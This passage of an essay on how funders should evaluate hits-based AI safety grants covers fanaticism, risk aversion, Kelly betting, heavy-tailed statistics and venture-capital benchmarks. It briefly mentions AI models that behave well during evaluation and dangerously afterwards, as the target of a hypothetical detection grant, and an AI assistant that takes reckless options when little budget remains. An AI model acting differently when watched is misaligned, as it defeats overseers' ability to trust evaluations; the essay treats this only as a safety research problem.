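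Anyone who accepts the whole series is reckless, in that they would give up any certain good for a tiny chance, however small, of a large enough payoff. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. For example, if the St Petersburg prizes are in units of value instead of dollars, a ticket for the game is worth more than any prize it can give. Whatever a player wins, they would do better to exchange it for a new ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than the old one was.

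The remaining option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas largely set this option aside. Someone who takes it can escape their dilemma, but may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no stable ranking of projects to fund.

Wilkinson defends the reckless side, which he calls fanaticism. His example is a choice between spending $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain and spending it on research with a tiny chance, say 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Like most people, he finds it counterintuitive to choose the research, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism must accept at least one of two consequences: their ranking of two gambles may reverse when every payoff is multiplied by the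 same number, or at some point an arbitrarily small difference in probability matters more than any difference in payoff.

Wilkinson also distrusts intuitions about low probabilities. He cites an experiment in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. A funding board that treats 1% as zero will reject every project with an ordinary hit rate. But a mistake about 1% doesn't show that intuitions about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ are wrong. The main objection to fanaticism is that it leads to the St Petersburg problem above. Beckstead and Thomas derive versions of that problem without assuming expected value theory.

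Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that in some situations people who maximize expected utility will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a single possibility. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each outcome is improbable enough to ignore.

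A similar problem arises when a funder divides its money. Suppose it ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, and it makes 10,000 independent grants that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of a hit. If it judges the grants one at a time, it will count each as worthless, even though together they have a 39% chance of at least one hit.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, in which people ignore only the most extreme results of a gamble, good or bad, except to break ties. But this still produces strange verdicts near the threshold, because a slightly higher probability of saving one life can outweigh a slightly lower probability of saving any number of lives. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this sort leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that someone who ignores improbable events will also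 be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Such a person would see no benefit in cutting the risk of a catastrophe from just below the threshold to almost nothing.

Pruss assumes that any reasonable threshold for ignoring a probability is below 1 in 100, and the examples in this debate usually involve far smaller probabilities. So the debate gives no good reason to ignore a project with a 1% chance of a hit. The debate matters more when a funder justifies a small grant by a one-in-a-billion effect on humanity's survival. Part of the problem there is that nobody has a record from which to estimate such a probability.

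### Three kinds of risk aversion

Even at ordinary probabilities, a funder may want to avoid risk. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, allows for this. It assigns each outcome a utility and ranks options by their average utility, weighted by probability. If utility is the square root of value, the first 100 units of value add 10 to utility, but the next 100 add only about 4. A funder who applies such a utility function to the state of the world cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes.

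A funder can instead be risk-averse about the difference it makes. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguish this from the benevolent desire for the world to be better. The two often lead to the same choices, but a funder who fears having achieved nothing may reject a project even when it offers the world better prospects.

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a third kind, in which aversion to risk affects the weight of probabilities. Start with the worst outcome of an option. Then add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For an option that gives a good outcome with probability p and a bad one otherwise, the value is

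u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.01% and a 99% chance gets about 98%, so worse outcomes count for more.

Suppose two projects cost the same. The sure project lowers the risk of harm from AI from 20% to 19.9%. The long shot has a 1% chance of lowering it to 5% and otherwise does nothing. The expected reduction is 0.1 percentage points for the sure project and 0.15 for the long shot. In the first column of the table, 20% is the probability of a single catastrophe. In the second, it is the share of a million people who will die in many separate accidents, so about 200,000 deaths are almost certain if neither project succeeds. The third column shows a different choice, in which the long shot is a form of insurance.

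| How the funder judges | One possible catastrophe | 200,000 expected deaths | Insurance against disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Long shot | Long shot | Sure project |
| Aversion to bad states of the world | Long shot | Depends on how strong | Long shot |
| Aversion to making little difference | Sure project, if lower risk counts as the difference | Sure project | Sure project |
| Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² | Long shot | Sure project | Long shot |

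With a single catastrophe, the sure project leaves a 19.9% chance that it happens. The long shot leaves a 99% chance of facing a 20% risk and a 1% chance of facing a 5% risk, which is 19.85% overall. The only possible final outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, and the long shot makes catastrophe less likely. Aversion to catastrophe, however strong, therefore can't justify choosing the sure project, and neither can Buchak's weighting when it is applied to the final outcomes.

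A funder who counts the reduction in risk as the difference it makes, and values that difference by its square root, would still rate the sure project about eight times as highly as the long shot. By choosing it, the funder would accept a higher chance of catastrophe in order to be certain of reducing the risk. But if the funder counts only catastrophes it actually prevents, even the sure project has just a 0.1% chance of making a difference, compared with 0.15% for the long shot.

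In the second column the amounts are real lives saved, and the case for caution is stronger. The sure project saves 1,000 people, and the long shot has a 1% chance of saving 150,000. With r(p) = p², that chance counts the same as saving 15 people for sure. A funder using Buchak's theory would choose the sure project whenever they gave a 1% chance a weight below about 0.67%. For a funder who is averse to bad states of the world, the answer depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of deaths. If harm is proportional to the number of deaths to the power 1.5, the long shot is still slightly better, but if it is proportional to the square, the sure project is better.

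Greaves and colleagues find that combining risk aversion with caring about the difference one makes oneself also leads to a strong form of collective defeat. Suppose 1,000 funders each face the choice in the second column, each for a different group of people. If all of them choose the sure project, they save a million people. If all choose the long shot and the results are independent, they save 1.5 million on average, with about an 87% chance of saving more than a million. So if every funder avoids the risk of failing, many more people will probably die.

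The third column shows that aversion to bad outcomes can favour a long shot. Suppose a world is worth 100 units and has a 1% chance of a disaster that would reduce its value to zero. A sure project adds 1 unit whether or not the disaster happens. An emergency measure would keep the value at 80 in a disaster but otherwise does nothing. The emergency measure has the lower expected benefit, 0.8 units against 1. But it improves the worst outcome so much that it is preferred by a funder using square-root utility over the state of the world, and by one using Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². A funder who fears making no difference rejects it, because it has a 99% chance of making none. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar effect when value has an upper limit. In a near-perfect society, a policy that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true can then be better than one that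 helps everyone if the theory is false, because extra benefits matter more in the worse world, where the theory is true.

Funders who work on a single possible catastrophe therefore can't reject long shots on the grounds that the stakes are too high to gamble. A long shot is the cautious choice if it lowers the overall chance of catastrophe more than a surer project would. Risk aversion is a better reason to prefer sure results when the harm is widespread and predictable, as with common forms of AI misuse.

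### Growth, ruin and the funder's budget

Another objection to expected value applies when gains and losses compound. Suppose a funder can stake any share of its budget on a coin toss that returns 2.1 times the stake or nothing. The average gain is 5% of the stake. If the funder stakes everything on every round, its average budget after ten rounds is about 1.6 times what it started with. But it has a 99.9% chance of ending with nothing, and the average comes entirely from the rare case in which it wins all ten tosses.

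John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much to stake in order to make a budget grow fastest in the long run. Sornette, in *Large deviations and portfolio optimization*, derives the answer for a bet that returns λ times the stake with probability p and nothing otherwise. The best share is

f* = (pλ − 1)/(λ − 1).

For the coin toss, the best share to stake is about 4.5% of the budget. After 1,000 rounds at that share, the typical budget is about 3.1 times the original and the average is about 9.7 times. (Sornette rounds the growth rates first and gets 2.7 and 7.4.) If the funder stakes more than about 9% each time, the typical budget shrinks while the average still grows. Even at the best share, growth takes about 3,500 rounds to become as large as the random fluctuations. Dividing the money among independent bets brings the result closer to the average, but Sornette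 notes that the number of bets required grows exponentially with time.

For long shots, the best share of the budget to stake, f*, is very small. If an investment has a 1% chance of returning 200 times the stake, its expected return is twice the stake, but f* is only about 0.5%. Staking 5% of the budget each round would still increase the expected budget by 5% a round, but the long-run growth rate would be about −2.7% a round.

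The physicist Ole Peters has used such examples to argue that the expected value of wealth is the wrong quantity for an individual, who lives through one sequence of results and not the average of many parallel ones. He recommends maximizing the growth rate over time. His critics reply that this amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which is one utility function among many. A person can reasonably have a different one, or may not have enough rounds for long-run growth to matter. Samuelson made a similar objection to Kelly's rule. The choice of quantity therefore depends on what someone wants from a budget, as well as on what will probably happen to it.

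A funder has reason to care about its budget in this way, since a foundation that loses its endowment can't pay for later opportunities. Kelly's reasoning applies to how it invests the endowment, and to grants if their results affect future donations. But most grants bring back no money even when they succeed, so a funder can't use the formula to decide how much to spend on each.

It applies even less directly to social value, because benefits add up rather than multiply. If one grant saves 1,000 lives and the next fails, the 1,000 people are still alive. Benefits can also add up across funders, so a field can continue to do well even if a foundation that supported it goes bankrupt.

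Human extinction is the exception because it would end all later value. A 1% risk every year leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Expected value already accounts for this if it includes the later years and how each decision affects the chance of reaching them. Maximizing a growth rate instead would need a further argument.

The possibility of ruin can also distort choices when only a few rounds remain. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies decision-makers that maximize only their expected total reward but must stop when their budget runs out. In one example, an AI assistant chooses how to answer a person whose accumulated satisfaction is 10. A moderate answer has an expected reward of 7. An extremely detailed one has an expected reward of 4.5, because it has a 5% chance of losing 100. But in the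 last round the assistant can lose no more than the remaining 10, so it calculates expected rewards of 9 for the detailed answer and 8 for the moderate one. With more rounds ahead, such a decision-maker can become too cautious, because it has future rewards to protect.

A grantmaker about to leave a job, or a foundation about to close, has the same incentive. The harm from a failed project may last long after either has stopped answering for it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a person who delegates a decision need not share the decision-maker's limit on losses. A board that wants its staff to maximize expected value therefore has to count harms that would come after the staff's contracts end.

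### How a horizon changes the ranking

A time horizon affects the value of the portfolio, whoever is making the decision. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of producing 40 units of good after two years, for an expected value of 4. A slower project has a 2% chance of producing 1,000 units. If it succeeds, it is equally likely to do so in any year from the sixth to the fifteenth. With no horizon, its expected value is 20, five times that of the quick project.

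If payoffs after five years come too late to help, the slow project is worth nothing. With a horizon of seven years, both projects are worth 4 units, and with a horizon of ten years, the slow one is worth 10. The projects and their chances of success are the same in all three cases.

The slow project may still help if it succeeds in year ten, so a three-year evaluation window does not lower its value. But a board that scores only the results it sees within that window gives later successes no value, and will prefer the quick project even when the slow one is better.

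Usually nobody knows when the horizon is. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that AI systems become so capable neither project can help any more. The quick project is then worth about 3.2 units and the slow one about 6.9, so the slow one is still better. At 20% a year, the quick project is worth about 2.6 units and the slow one about 2.3. Two funders can therefore agree on how likely each project is to succeed and how much good it would do, but rank them differently because they disagree about how soon such systems will arrive.

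## What a short record can and cannot show

A funder that has decided to maximize expected value still has to estimate it, and after a few years the most obvious evidence is its own record. The board in the opening example has fifty projects and no hits. What it can conclude depends on the hit rate the funder claimed, how long hits take to appear, and how many of the fifty projects were separate attempts.

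### A record with no hits

If the hit rate is p and the projects are independent, the chance of no hits in n projects is

(1 − p)^n.

At a hit rate of 1%, the chance of having no hits is about 61% after 50 projects, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. A funder needs 299 projects to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse, to find the hit rates that would make a blank record surprising. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the 95% upper bound on the hit rate is about 3/n. The textbook *Theory of Financial Risk* uses the same approximation to estimate how large the largest of N observations is likely to be.

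If none of fifty projects succeeds, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate at about 6% (the exact figure is 5.8%). A record with no successes is therefore strong evidence against a claim of a high hit rate. Coefficient Giving's example of a risky grant had a 10% chance of success, and fifty independent grants like it would all fail only about 0.5% of the time. If the funder had claimed a hit rate of 1%, no successes would be the most likely result.

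The probability that the hit rate is below 6% depends partly on what the board believed beforehand, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. Suppose the board thought the funder equally likely to have a hit rate of 2% or 0.5%. Fifty failures have a 36% chance at the higher rate and a 78% chance at the lower, so the board's confidence in the higher rate should fall from 50% to 32%. This change is meaningful but hardly enough to justify closing a programme.

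Both assumptions behind the formula can fail, and each failure weakens the evidence. If the fifty projects are ten versions each of five ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the board has seen only five trials, and the upper bound rises to 45%. If only a fifth of eventual hits show up within three years, the 5.8% bound applies to those early hits alone, and the eventual hit rate could be as high as 29%. (The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that has run for some time without an incident.)

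### When the better portfolio looks worse

Suppose each project in portfolio A yields 2 units for certain, while each project in portfolio B has a 1% chance of yielding 300 units and otherwise yields nothing. B's projects are worth 3 units each on average, 50% more than A's, but an evaluator who compares the two portfolios' total yields will often find A ahead.

| Projects in each | A's total | Hits B needs to keep up | Chance that B looks worse |
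|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 61% |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 37% |
| 150 | 300 | 1 | 22% |
| 151 | 302 | 2 | 55% |
| 200 | 400 | 2 | 40% |
| 300 | 600 | 2 | 20% |
| 301 | 602 | 3 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 7 | 13% |

The chance that B looks worse than A sometimes jumps up as projects are added, because A's total grows by 2 units at a time and B's by 300. Up to 150 projects, one hit is enough for B to match or beat A, and each extra project makes a hit more likely. With the 151st project, A reaches 302 units and B needs two hits. At 200 projects, B has a 13% chance of no hits and a 27% chance of exactly one, so it has a 40% chance of looking worse. The jumps get smaller as the number of projects grows, but even after 1,000 projects B looks worse about one time in eight.

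After 50 projects, B's observed average can't be close to its true average of 3 units, because it is 0 with no hits and 6 with one. A board that sees no hits will probably think B is worthless, and a board that sees one will think B is three times as good as A.

The two portfolios are equally good if B's hit rate is 2/300, or about 0.67%. To justify preferring A, the board would need evidence that B's rate is lower, which by the 3/n rule takes about 450 projects in a row without a hit.

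### Convergence when payoffs are Pareto

Every hit in portfolio B has the same size. If hit sizes also vary, following a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α between 1 and 2, their mean is finite but their variance is infinite, which makes the record much harder to interpret.

The largest of n payoffs is typically about the size that one project in n exceeds. Setting (m/x)^α, the share of projects with payoffs above x, equal to 1/n gives x = m × n^(1/α). When α is below 2, this grows faster than √n, the rate at which ordinary random errors add up, so the largest payoffs determine the error in the total. The error in the average is the error in the total divided by n, so it shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1).

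To halve that error, a funder needs 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as many projects. That is 8 times as many at α = 1.5, 32 times at 1.25 and, as mentioned earlier, about 2,000 times at 1.1.

These factors describe large samples, and the error falls more slowly in short records. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how quickly averages stabilize over the first hundred observations. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, his figures imply that going from one project to 100 cuts the error to about 29% of its original size, compared with 22% under the large-sample formula. At that pace, halving the error takes about 13 times as many projects. Even with α = 3, where the variance is finite, Taleb finds that it takes 543 observations to get an average as stable as 30 observations from a bell curve would give. For the "80/20" distribution, with α around 1.14, he finds that it takes more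 than a billion.

### Why the average is usually too low

A short record also tends to understate the average payoff. In the earlier example with α = 1.1, the average project was worth 11 units and cost 5. The table shows the median size of the largest payoff in a record, and the record's expected average payoff when its largest payoff is that size.

| Projects | Largest payoff | Average payoff in the record |
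|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 745 | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 400,000 | 8.4 |

So a typical record of fifty projects makes this portfolio look like a loss, although it is worth more than twice what it costs. About two thirds of its expected value comes from payoffs above 49 units, larger than any in such a record. A few records contain a payoff in the hundreds or thousands, and their averages are far above 11.

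In large samples, the chance that the average falls below the true mean approaches 1/α, which is 91% for α = 1.1 and 67% for α = 1.5. Adding projects makes the shortfall smaller but not less likely. A short record therefore tends to understate rare benefits, and it tends to understate rare harms for the same reason. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) gives the example of losses with an exponent of 1.15, where more than 90% of observations are better than the true mean.

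No better way of estimating the mean removes the problem. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) prove this in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* with two simple distributions. One yields c with probability p, the other yields −c with probability p, and both otherwise yield zero. Their means are pc and −pc, but each produces a record of n zeros with probability (1 − p)^n. Any estimate made from that record is wrong by at least pc for one of them. With a 1% chance of gaining or losing 300 units, the true means are 3 and −3, and there is a 61% chance that fifty projects all yield zero, in which case an evaluator can't tell from the record even whether the mean is positive or negative. The same method shows that, without further knowledge of the distribution, no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than the rate above.

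That result concerns the worst case, but Dang, Song and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimality in Mean Estimation* that expecting real payoffs to be easier requires a further assumption. For any distribution with a finite mean, they construct a second one with a clearly different mean that n observations can't reliably tell apart from the first. The second distribution resembles the first, since it never makes any payoff more than twice as likely. Assuming that payoffs are symmetric around their mean would help, but a portfolio of many failures and a few hits is far from symmetric. A funder therefore needs outside evidence about the largest payoffs.

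### Estimators that throw the hits away

Statisticians often recommend alternatives to the ordinary average for heavy-tailed data. The median of means divides the record into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. A trimmed mean removes or caps the most extreme values before averaging. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) notes that both converge at the best possible rate even when the variance is infinite, though the constants in their guarantees are large.

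A median of group averages and a trimmed mean would both almost always put the value of portfolio B at zero, although its true mean is 3. If an evaluator divides 100 projects into ten groups of ten, each group has about a 10% chance of containing a hit, so the median of the ten averages is zero in more than 99.8% of records. Averaging after removing the top and bottom 5% of projects also gives zero unless B has had at least six hits, which is even less likely than a median above zero.

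This is consistent with the theory. For 100 projects like B's, Lugosi and Mendelson's guarantee for the median of means would put the estimate within about 29 units of the true mean, with 95% confidence. Zero is well inside that range. The guarantee protects against wildly wrong estimates, but it is too loose for the board, which wants to know whether the mean is 3 or less than 2.

Dang and colleagues explain that an event much rarer than one in n probably won't appear in a record of n observations, and that ignoring it does little harm if it contributes little to the mean. In a hits-based portfolio, such an event may contribute almost all of the mean. Trimming the largest payoffs still makes sense if the evaluator suspects they are errors, such as a success that several funders have each claimed in full. Trimming can also help describe how the ordinary projects are doing, but someone then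 has to add the value of the hits back in.

### One project can make the record

A very good record is also hard to interpret. Bardou (1999) explains in *Cooling gases with Lévy flights* that when α is below 1, the largest payoff is of the same order of magnitude as the total, however many projects there are. When α is between 1 and 2, the total eventually grows in proportion to the number of projects, but the largest payoffs still account for most of the gap between the total and its expected value. In the record of fifty projects above, replacing the largest payoff of 49 units with one of 500 would raise the average from 4.5 to about 13.5. Even if all funders were equally good, about one in twenty would have a payoff that large.

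Filiasi, Livan and colleagues (2012), in *On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions*, studied how an unusually high average arises. With thin tails, nearly all the observations are somewhat higher than usual, as if they came from a distribution with a higher mean. With heavy tails, one observation accounts for the entire excess and the others look ordinary. Their formal result assumes a finite variance, but it covers lognormal distributions, which fitted the patent data best.

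An evaluator can remove the largest success and look at the rest. If the remaining projects are ordinary, luck is enough to explain the record. If they are better than comparable projects elsewhere, that is evidence of judgement. The test is less clear when projects' outcomes are linked. Filiasi and colleagues found that large movements in share prices were more often gradual drifts than single jumps, because successive changes were correlated. Similarly, if a field suddenly became fashionable, the results of all a funder's projects could improve at once.

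Adjusting the record for risk makes matters worse. Investors often rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. A hit raises both the average and the standard deviation. If one project out of n pays x and the rest pay nothing, the average divided by the standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1). For fifty projects that is about 0.14, whether x is 10 units or 10 million. In *Great year, bad Sharpe?*, Smerlak (2024) examined simulated returns and 1,608 exchange-traded funds and found that the funds with the highest returns never had the highest Sharpe ratios. A board using such a score would mark down the grantmaker whose project had worked best.

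### What a ceiling changes

If payoffs have a ceiling, such as eliminating all risk of catastrophe, their mean and variance are finite, and the error in the average shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n.

The ceiling also lowers the portfolio's value. In the example with α = 1.1, capping every payoff at 1,000 units reduces the mean from 11 units to 6, just above the cost of 5. About one project in 2,000 would reach the cap, so a funder with fifty projects would almost certainly see none that did. The standard deviation of the average for fifty projects would still be about 4.6 units, far too large for the funder to tell whether the portfolio was worth its cost.

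The bell-curve approximation also takes many projects to become useful. *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process* estimates that this happens when the standard deviation of the total reaches the size of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 units, that takes about 930 projects. Until then, the record behaves much as it would without a ceiling.

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) describes how the estimated exponent can be below 1, implying an infinite mean, when outcomes have a ceiling so high that almost no observation comes near it. The true mean must still be finite. War deaths are an example, since a war can't kill more people than are alive. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates the true mean by combining the shape of the tail with that limit. For wars above the lower casualty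 thresholds it examines, the estimate is almost three times the average in the historical record. A safety funder could do the same in principle, but it would need a defensible ceiling and a good estimate of the exponent, and it can't get either from fifty projects.

### Do venture capitalists beat chance?

Venture capitalists have the same problem and far more data. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, analysed 8,249 investors and 26,522 start-ups founded between 2010 and 2022. (The start-up count adds up three funding stages, so the same company can appear more than once.) For each investment, they divided the amount the company raised in its next funding round by the amount raised in the current one. If the company raised nothing more within three years, they scored the investment as zero. An investor's score is the average of these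 multiples.

Knicker and colleagues then built 1,000 random portfolios for every investor. Each replaced every investment with a random one from the same year, industry and region, which removed the investor's choice of company. The real portfolios were slightly less likely than the random ones to score at or near zero. But among portfolios with a multiple of 5 or more, the researchers couldn't distinguish the real distribution from the random one.

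They also asked whether the very best investors had done better than luck would allow. Comparing the top investor with the average one is unfair, because someone will come first even if all are equally skilled. If 1,000 funders each back fifty projects with a 1% hit rate, they will average half a hit each, but there is about an 80% chance that at least one will have four or more. The right comparison for the top funder is the best result that chance would produce among that many funders.

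The rank benchmark makes this comparison for every position. Let ρ(M) be the density of random portfolios at multiple M, F(M) the share below M, and S(M) the share above. If N investors choose at random, the density of the k-th best result is proportional to

S(M)^(k − 1) × ρ(M) × F(M)^(N − k).

The three factors stand for k − 1 investors doing better than M, one at M and the remaining N − k doing worse. Knicker and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how far each real investor was from the benchmark average for the same rank. Most gaps were within two standard deviations, and the top investors tended to fall slightly below their benchmark.

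The funding multiple is a rough measure of success. Knicker and colleagues didn't have company valuations, so they had to assume that companies sell a similar share of their equity in successive rounds. A multiple of zero can mean that a company failed, or that it became profitable and needed no more money. Investors often don't disclose failed deals, and the data don't show how much each investor put into a company. A company that grows a hundredfold over several rounds may appear only as a series of moderate multiples, so the measure could miss the large payoffs that matter.

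By design, the benchmark also doesn't measure some kinds of skill. An investor who moved into the right industry early gets no credit for it, because the random portfolios move into it too. For a safety funder, choosing the right problem may matter more than choosing among the teams working on it. The random portfolios contain only companies that some investor in the data had backed, so the test can't show whether investors as a group choose better than someone picking at random from everyone who asked for money.

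### Evidence of lasting skill

Other studies do find signs of skill. According to Knicker and colleagues, Kaplan and Schoar found that private equity investors who have done well tend to do well again, and Gompers and others found the same using evidence on people who had founded several companies. Korteweg and Sørensen found that skill explains some of the differences between funds, but that returns are too noisy to separate skilled managers easily from lucky ones.

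These findings can all be true at once. Suppose half of a large group of funders have a hit rate of 1.5% and the other half 0.5%, and each backs fifty projects. About 62% of the funders will have no hits and 10% will have two or more. If they all had a hit rate of 1%, the figures would be 61% and 9%. An evaluator who looked only at the distribution of results would hardly notice that half the funders were three times as good as the others.

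If every funder backs another fifty projects, those with at least one hit in the first round have a 44% chance of a hit in the second, compared with 34% for those with none. So skill does produce persistence, even though it barely changes the distribution. But reliably detecting a difference of that size takes several hundred funders, and Manifund's bulletin lists thirteen.

Early luck can become a lasting advantage for investors, as it can for researchers, so persistent success doesn't prove good judgement either. Knicker and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out access, reputation and networks, among other things. In AI safety, strong applicants may go first to a funder with a famous grant, even if that funder is no better than others at choosing among the same applications.

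The direct way to test a single funder is to compare its hit rate with that of an ordinary funder. Suppose the ordinary rate is 1% and this funder's is 2%. If the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of rating an ordinary funder as better than ordinary and a 20% chance of failing to recognize the better one, the test requires about 900 projects.

### Eight research funders against a base rate

An evaluator can get an answer much sooner by counting something more common than a hit. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes a protocol for judging whether someone can spot promising topics early. Before anyone knows the outcome, the evaluator fixes the date, the list of candidate topics, the rule for success and the comparison with chance. In Gracia's protocol, a biomedical topic succeeds if the number of papers on it per year at least triples within three years and reaches 100.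 It fails if the number falls by at least 30%.

How good a funder's success rate looks depends heavily on the comparison. Only 1.4% of all the topics Gracia tracked succeeded, but among the candidates his detection software had preselected, chance alone gave a success rate of 22.3%. A funder with a 21% success rate would look excellent compared with all the topics but ordinary compared with the preselected ones.

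Gracia applied the rule retrospectively to eight public and private research funders. For each funder and each year from 2017 to 2022, he took the candidate topics that appeared in the most grants, up to a limit of twenty.

| Funder | Topics that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | 35.8% | 27.8–44.7% |
| European Commission | 35.8% | 27.8–44.7% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 22.7–49.2% |
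| Wellcome | 28.8% | 21.2–37.9% |
| French National Research Agency (ANR) | 27.4% | 20.1–36.3% |
| US National Science Foundation | 25.8% | 18.8–34.3% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 20.8% | 14.5–28.9% |
| Gates Foundation | 20.8% | 14.1–29.4% |
| Chance | 22.3% | |

Only the first two funders are clearly above chance. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's interval barely excludes the chance rate. Its result rests on 46 entries, and most of its successes come from one family of topics in single-cell biology. The intervals for the other five funders all include the chance rate.

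This is weak evidence about the funders' judgement. Gracia calls the study exploratory. He counted a grant only if its text contained the exact name of a topic, and nobody has checked the matches by hand. His software's lists scored 70.8%, but he developed the software knowing which topics had succeeded, and he has a financial interest in the company that sells the lists. He has sealed six more lists, which he will judge in 2029 and 2030.

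The larger problem is that the rule counts growth in a literature, which is not a funder's goal. A fashionable topic can count as a success without doing anyone any good. Grants also pay for papers, so a topic may grow partly because the funder chose it. However, the test needs far less data. With the same error rates as before, detecting a doubling from 22% to 44% takes roughly 30 topics, compared with 900 projects for a doubling from 1% to 2%.

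Judging funders after three years may also be unfair to those who arrive early. Of the topics Wellcome first funded at least five years before the starting date, 18.2% succeeded, compared with 31.9% of those it first funded in the two years before that date. Gracia warns that this gap is close to noise, and that an early grant may have used a topic's name in a different sense. When he measured the timing of Wellcome's first grant from the year the topic entered the literature, the success rate no longer rose steadily as funding came later.

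## Choosing a portfolio before any result is in

If it takes hundreds of projects to recognize a good funder, a board can't wait for a track record before making its next grant. It has to compare proposals by what it expects them to achieve, and choosing those with the highest estimates introduces its own error.

### Estimating one grant

Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes how staff who fund global health and farm animal welfare make such comparisons. They convert each grant's expected benefit into a common unit, the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year in the United States. Some of their calculations start from a grantee's track record, and others from how the grant would achieve its goal and how likely that is. Safety research nearly always needs the second approach, because no team has a track record of preventing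 AI catastrophes.

The table estimates the expected benefit of a hypothetical $1 million grant to a team that wants to build a test to detect AI models that behave well during evaluation and dangerously afterwards. The benefit is the product of four uncertain inputs and the number of people a catastrophe would kill, assumed to be a billion. The last column shows how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

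| Input | Low | Middle | High | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test works | 4% | 10% | 25% | 480–3,000 |
| Chance that developers adopt it if it works | 20% | 40% | 80% | 600–2,400 |
| Share of the benefit that needs this grant | 10% | 30% | 90% | 400–3,600 |
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe if they adopt it (percentage points) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 120–12,000 |

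With every input at its middle value, the grant averts 1,200 deaths in expectation, more than twice as many as the safe $1 million grant in the earlier example. It averts 8 with every input at its low value and 180,000 with every input at its high value. The size of the effect matters most, because it can change the answer by a factor of 100, while no other input changes it by more than a factor of nine.

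The middle value is also the wrong one to use for the size of the effect. If the funder is 90% sure that the effect lies within the range, and its uncertainty is lognormal, the mean is about 2.7 times the middle value, which raises the estimate to about 3,200 deaths. Much of that estimate comes from the top of the range, which the funder knows least about.

The estimate so far leaves out harm. In the worst plausible case, the grant produces a test that gives developers false confidence in a dangerous model. At the middle values, a 1.2% chance of raising the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cancel the expected benefit.

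An early post on Coefficient Giving's website, written when the team was part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is cautious about such estimates. The team considered the likelihood of success much easier to judge than the upside, and it preferred a project with only a good chance of success to one with only a large upside. It was still open to unproven projects if the people were strong and the plan would produce useful feedback along the way. This approach is a reasonable response to the last row of the table, but a funder who applied it strictly would reject most of the long shots discussed here.

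Comparing two safety grants is easier than estimating the value of one. If both address the same danger, the number of deaths it could cause cancels out of the comparison. If both would work in a similar way, much of the uncertainty about the size of the effect cancels out too.

### What one more dollar adds

A common shortcut is to estimate how much good the whole field does and divide by the number of researchers. This gives the average value of a researcher, which is usually higher than the value of adding one more. Earlier researchers have already taken many of the best problems, and others would have made some of a newcomer's discoveries anyway.

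Suppose each doubling of the field's total effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Growing from 1 unit to 1,024 takes ten doublings and lowers the chance by ten points, an average of about 0.0098 points per unit. The next unit lowers it by 0.0014 points, about a seventh as much.

The same reasoning applies to money. Manifund estimates that AI safety funding in 2026 will be about 3.2 times its 2025 level. If the benefit were proportional to the logarithm of a year's spending, an extra dollar in 2026 would do about 31% as much good as an extra dollar in 2025.

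Nobody has measured the real curve, and it may have steps. For example, a laboratory that needs eight people to run gets little from the first seven. Resources other than money can also be scarce. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. If grantmakers are as scarce as this recruitment post suggests, an extra dollar may go unspent and an extra grantmaker is worth a great deal.

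### The optimizer's curse

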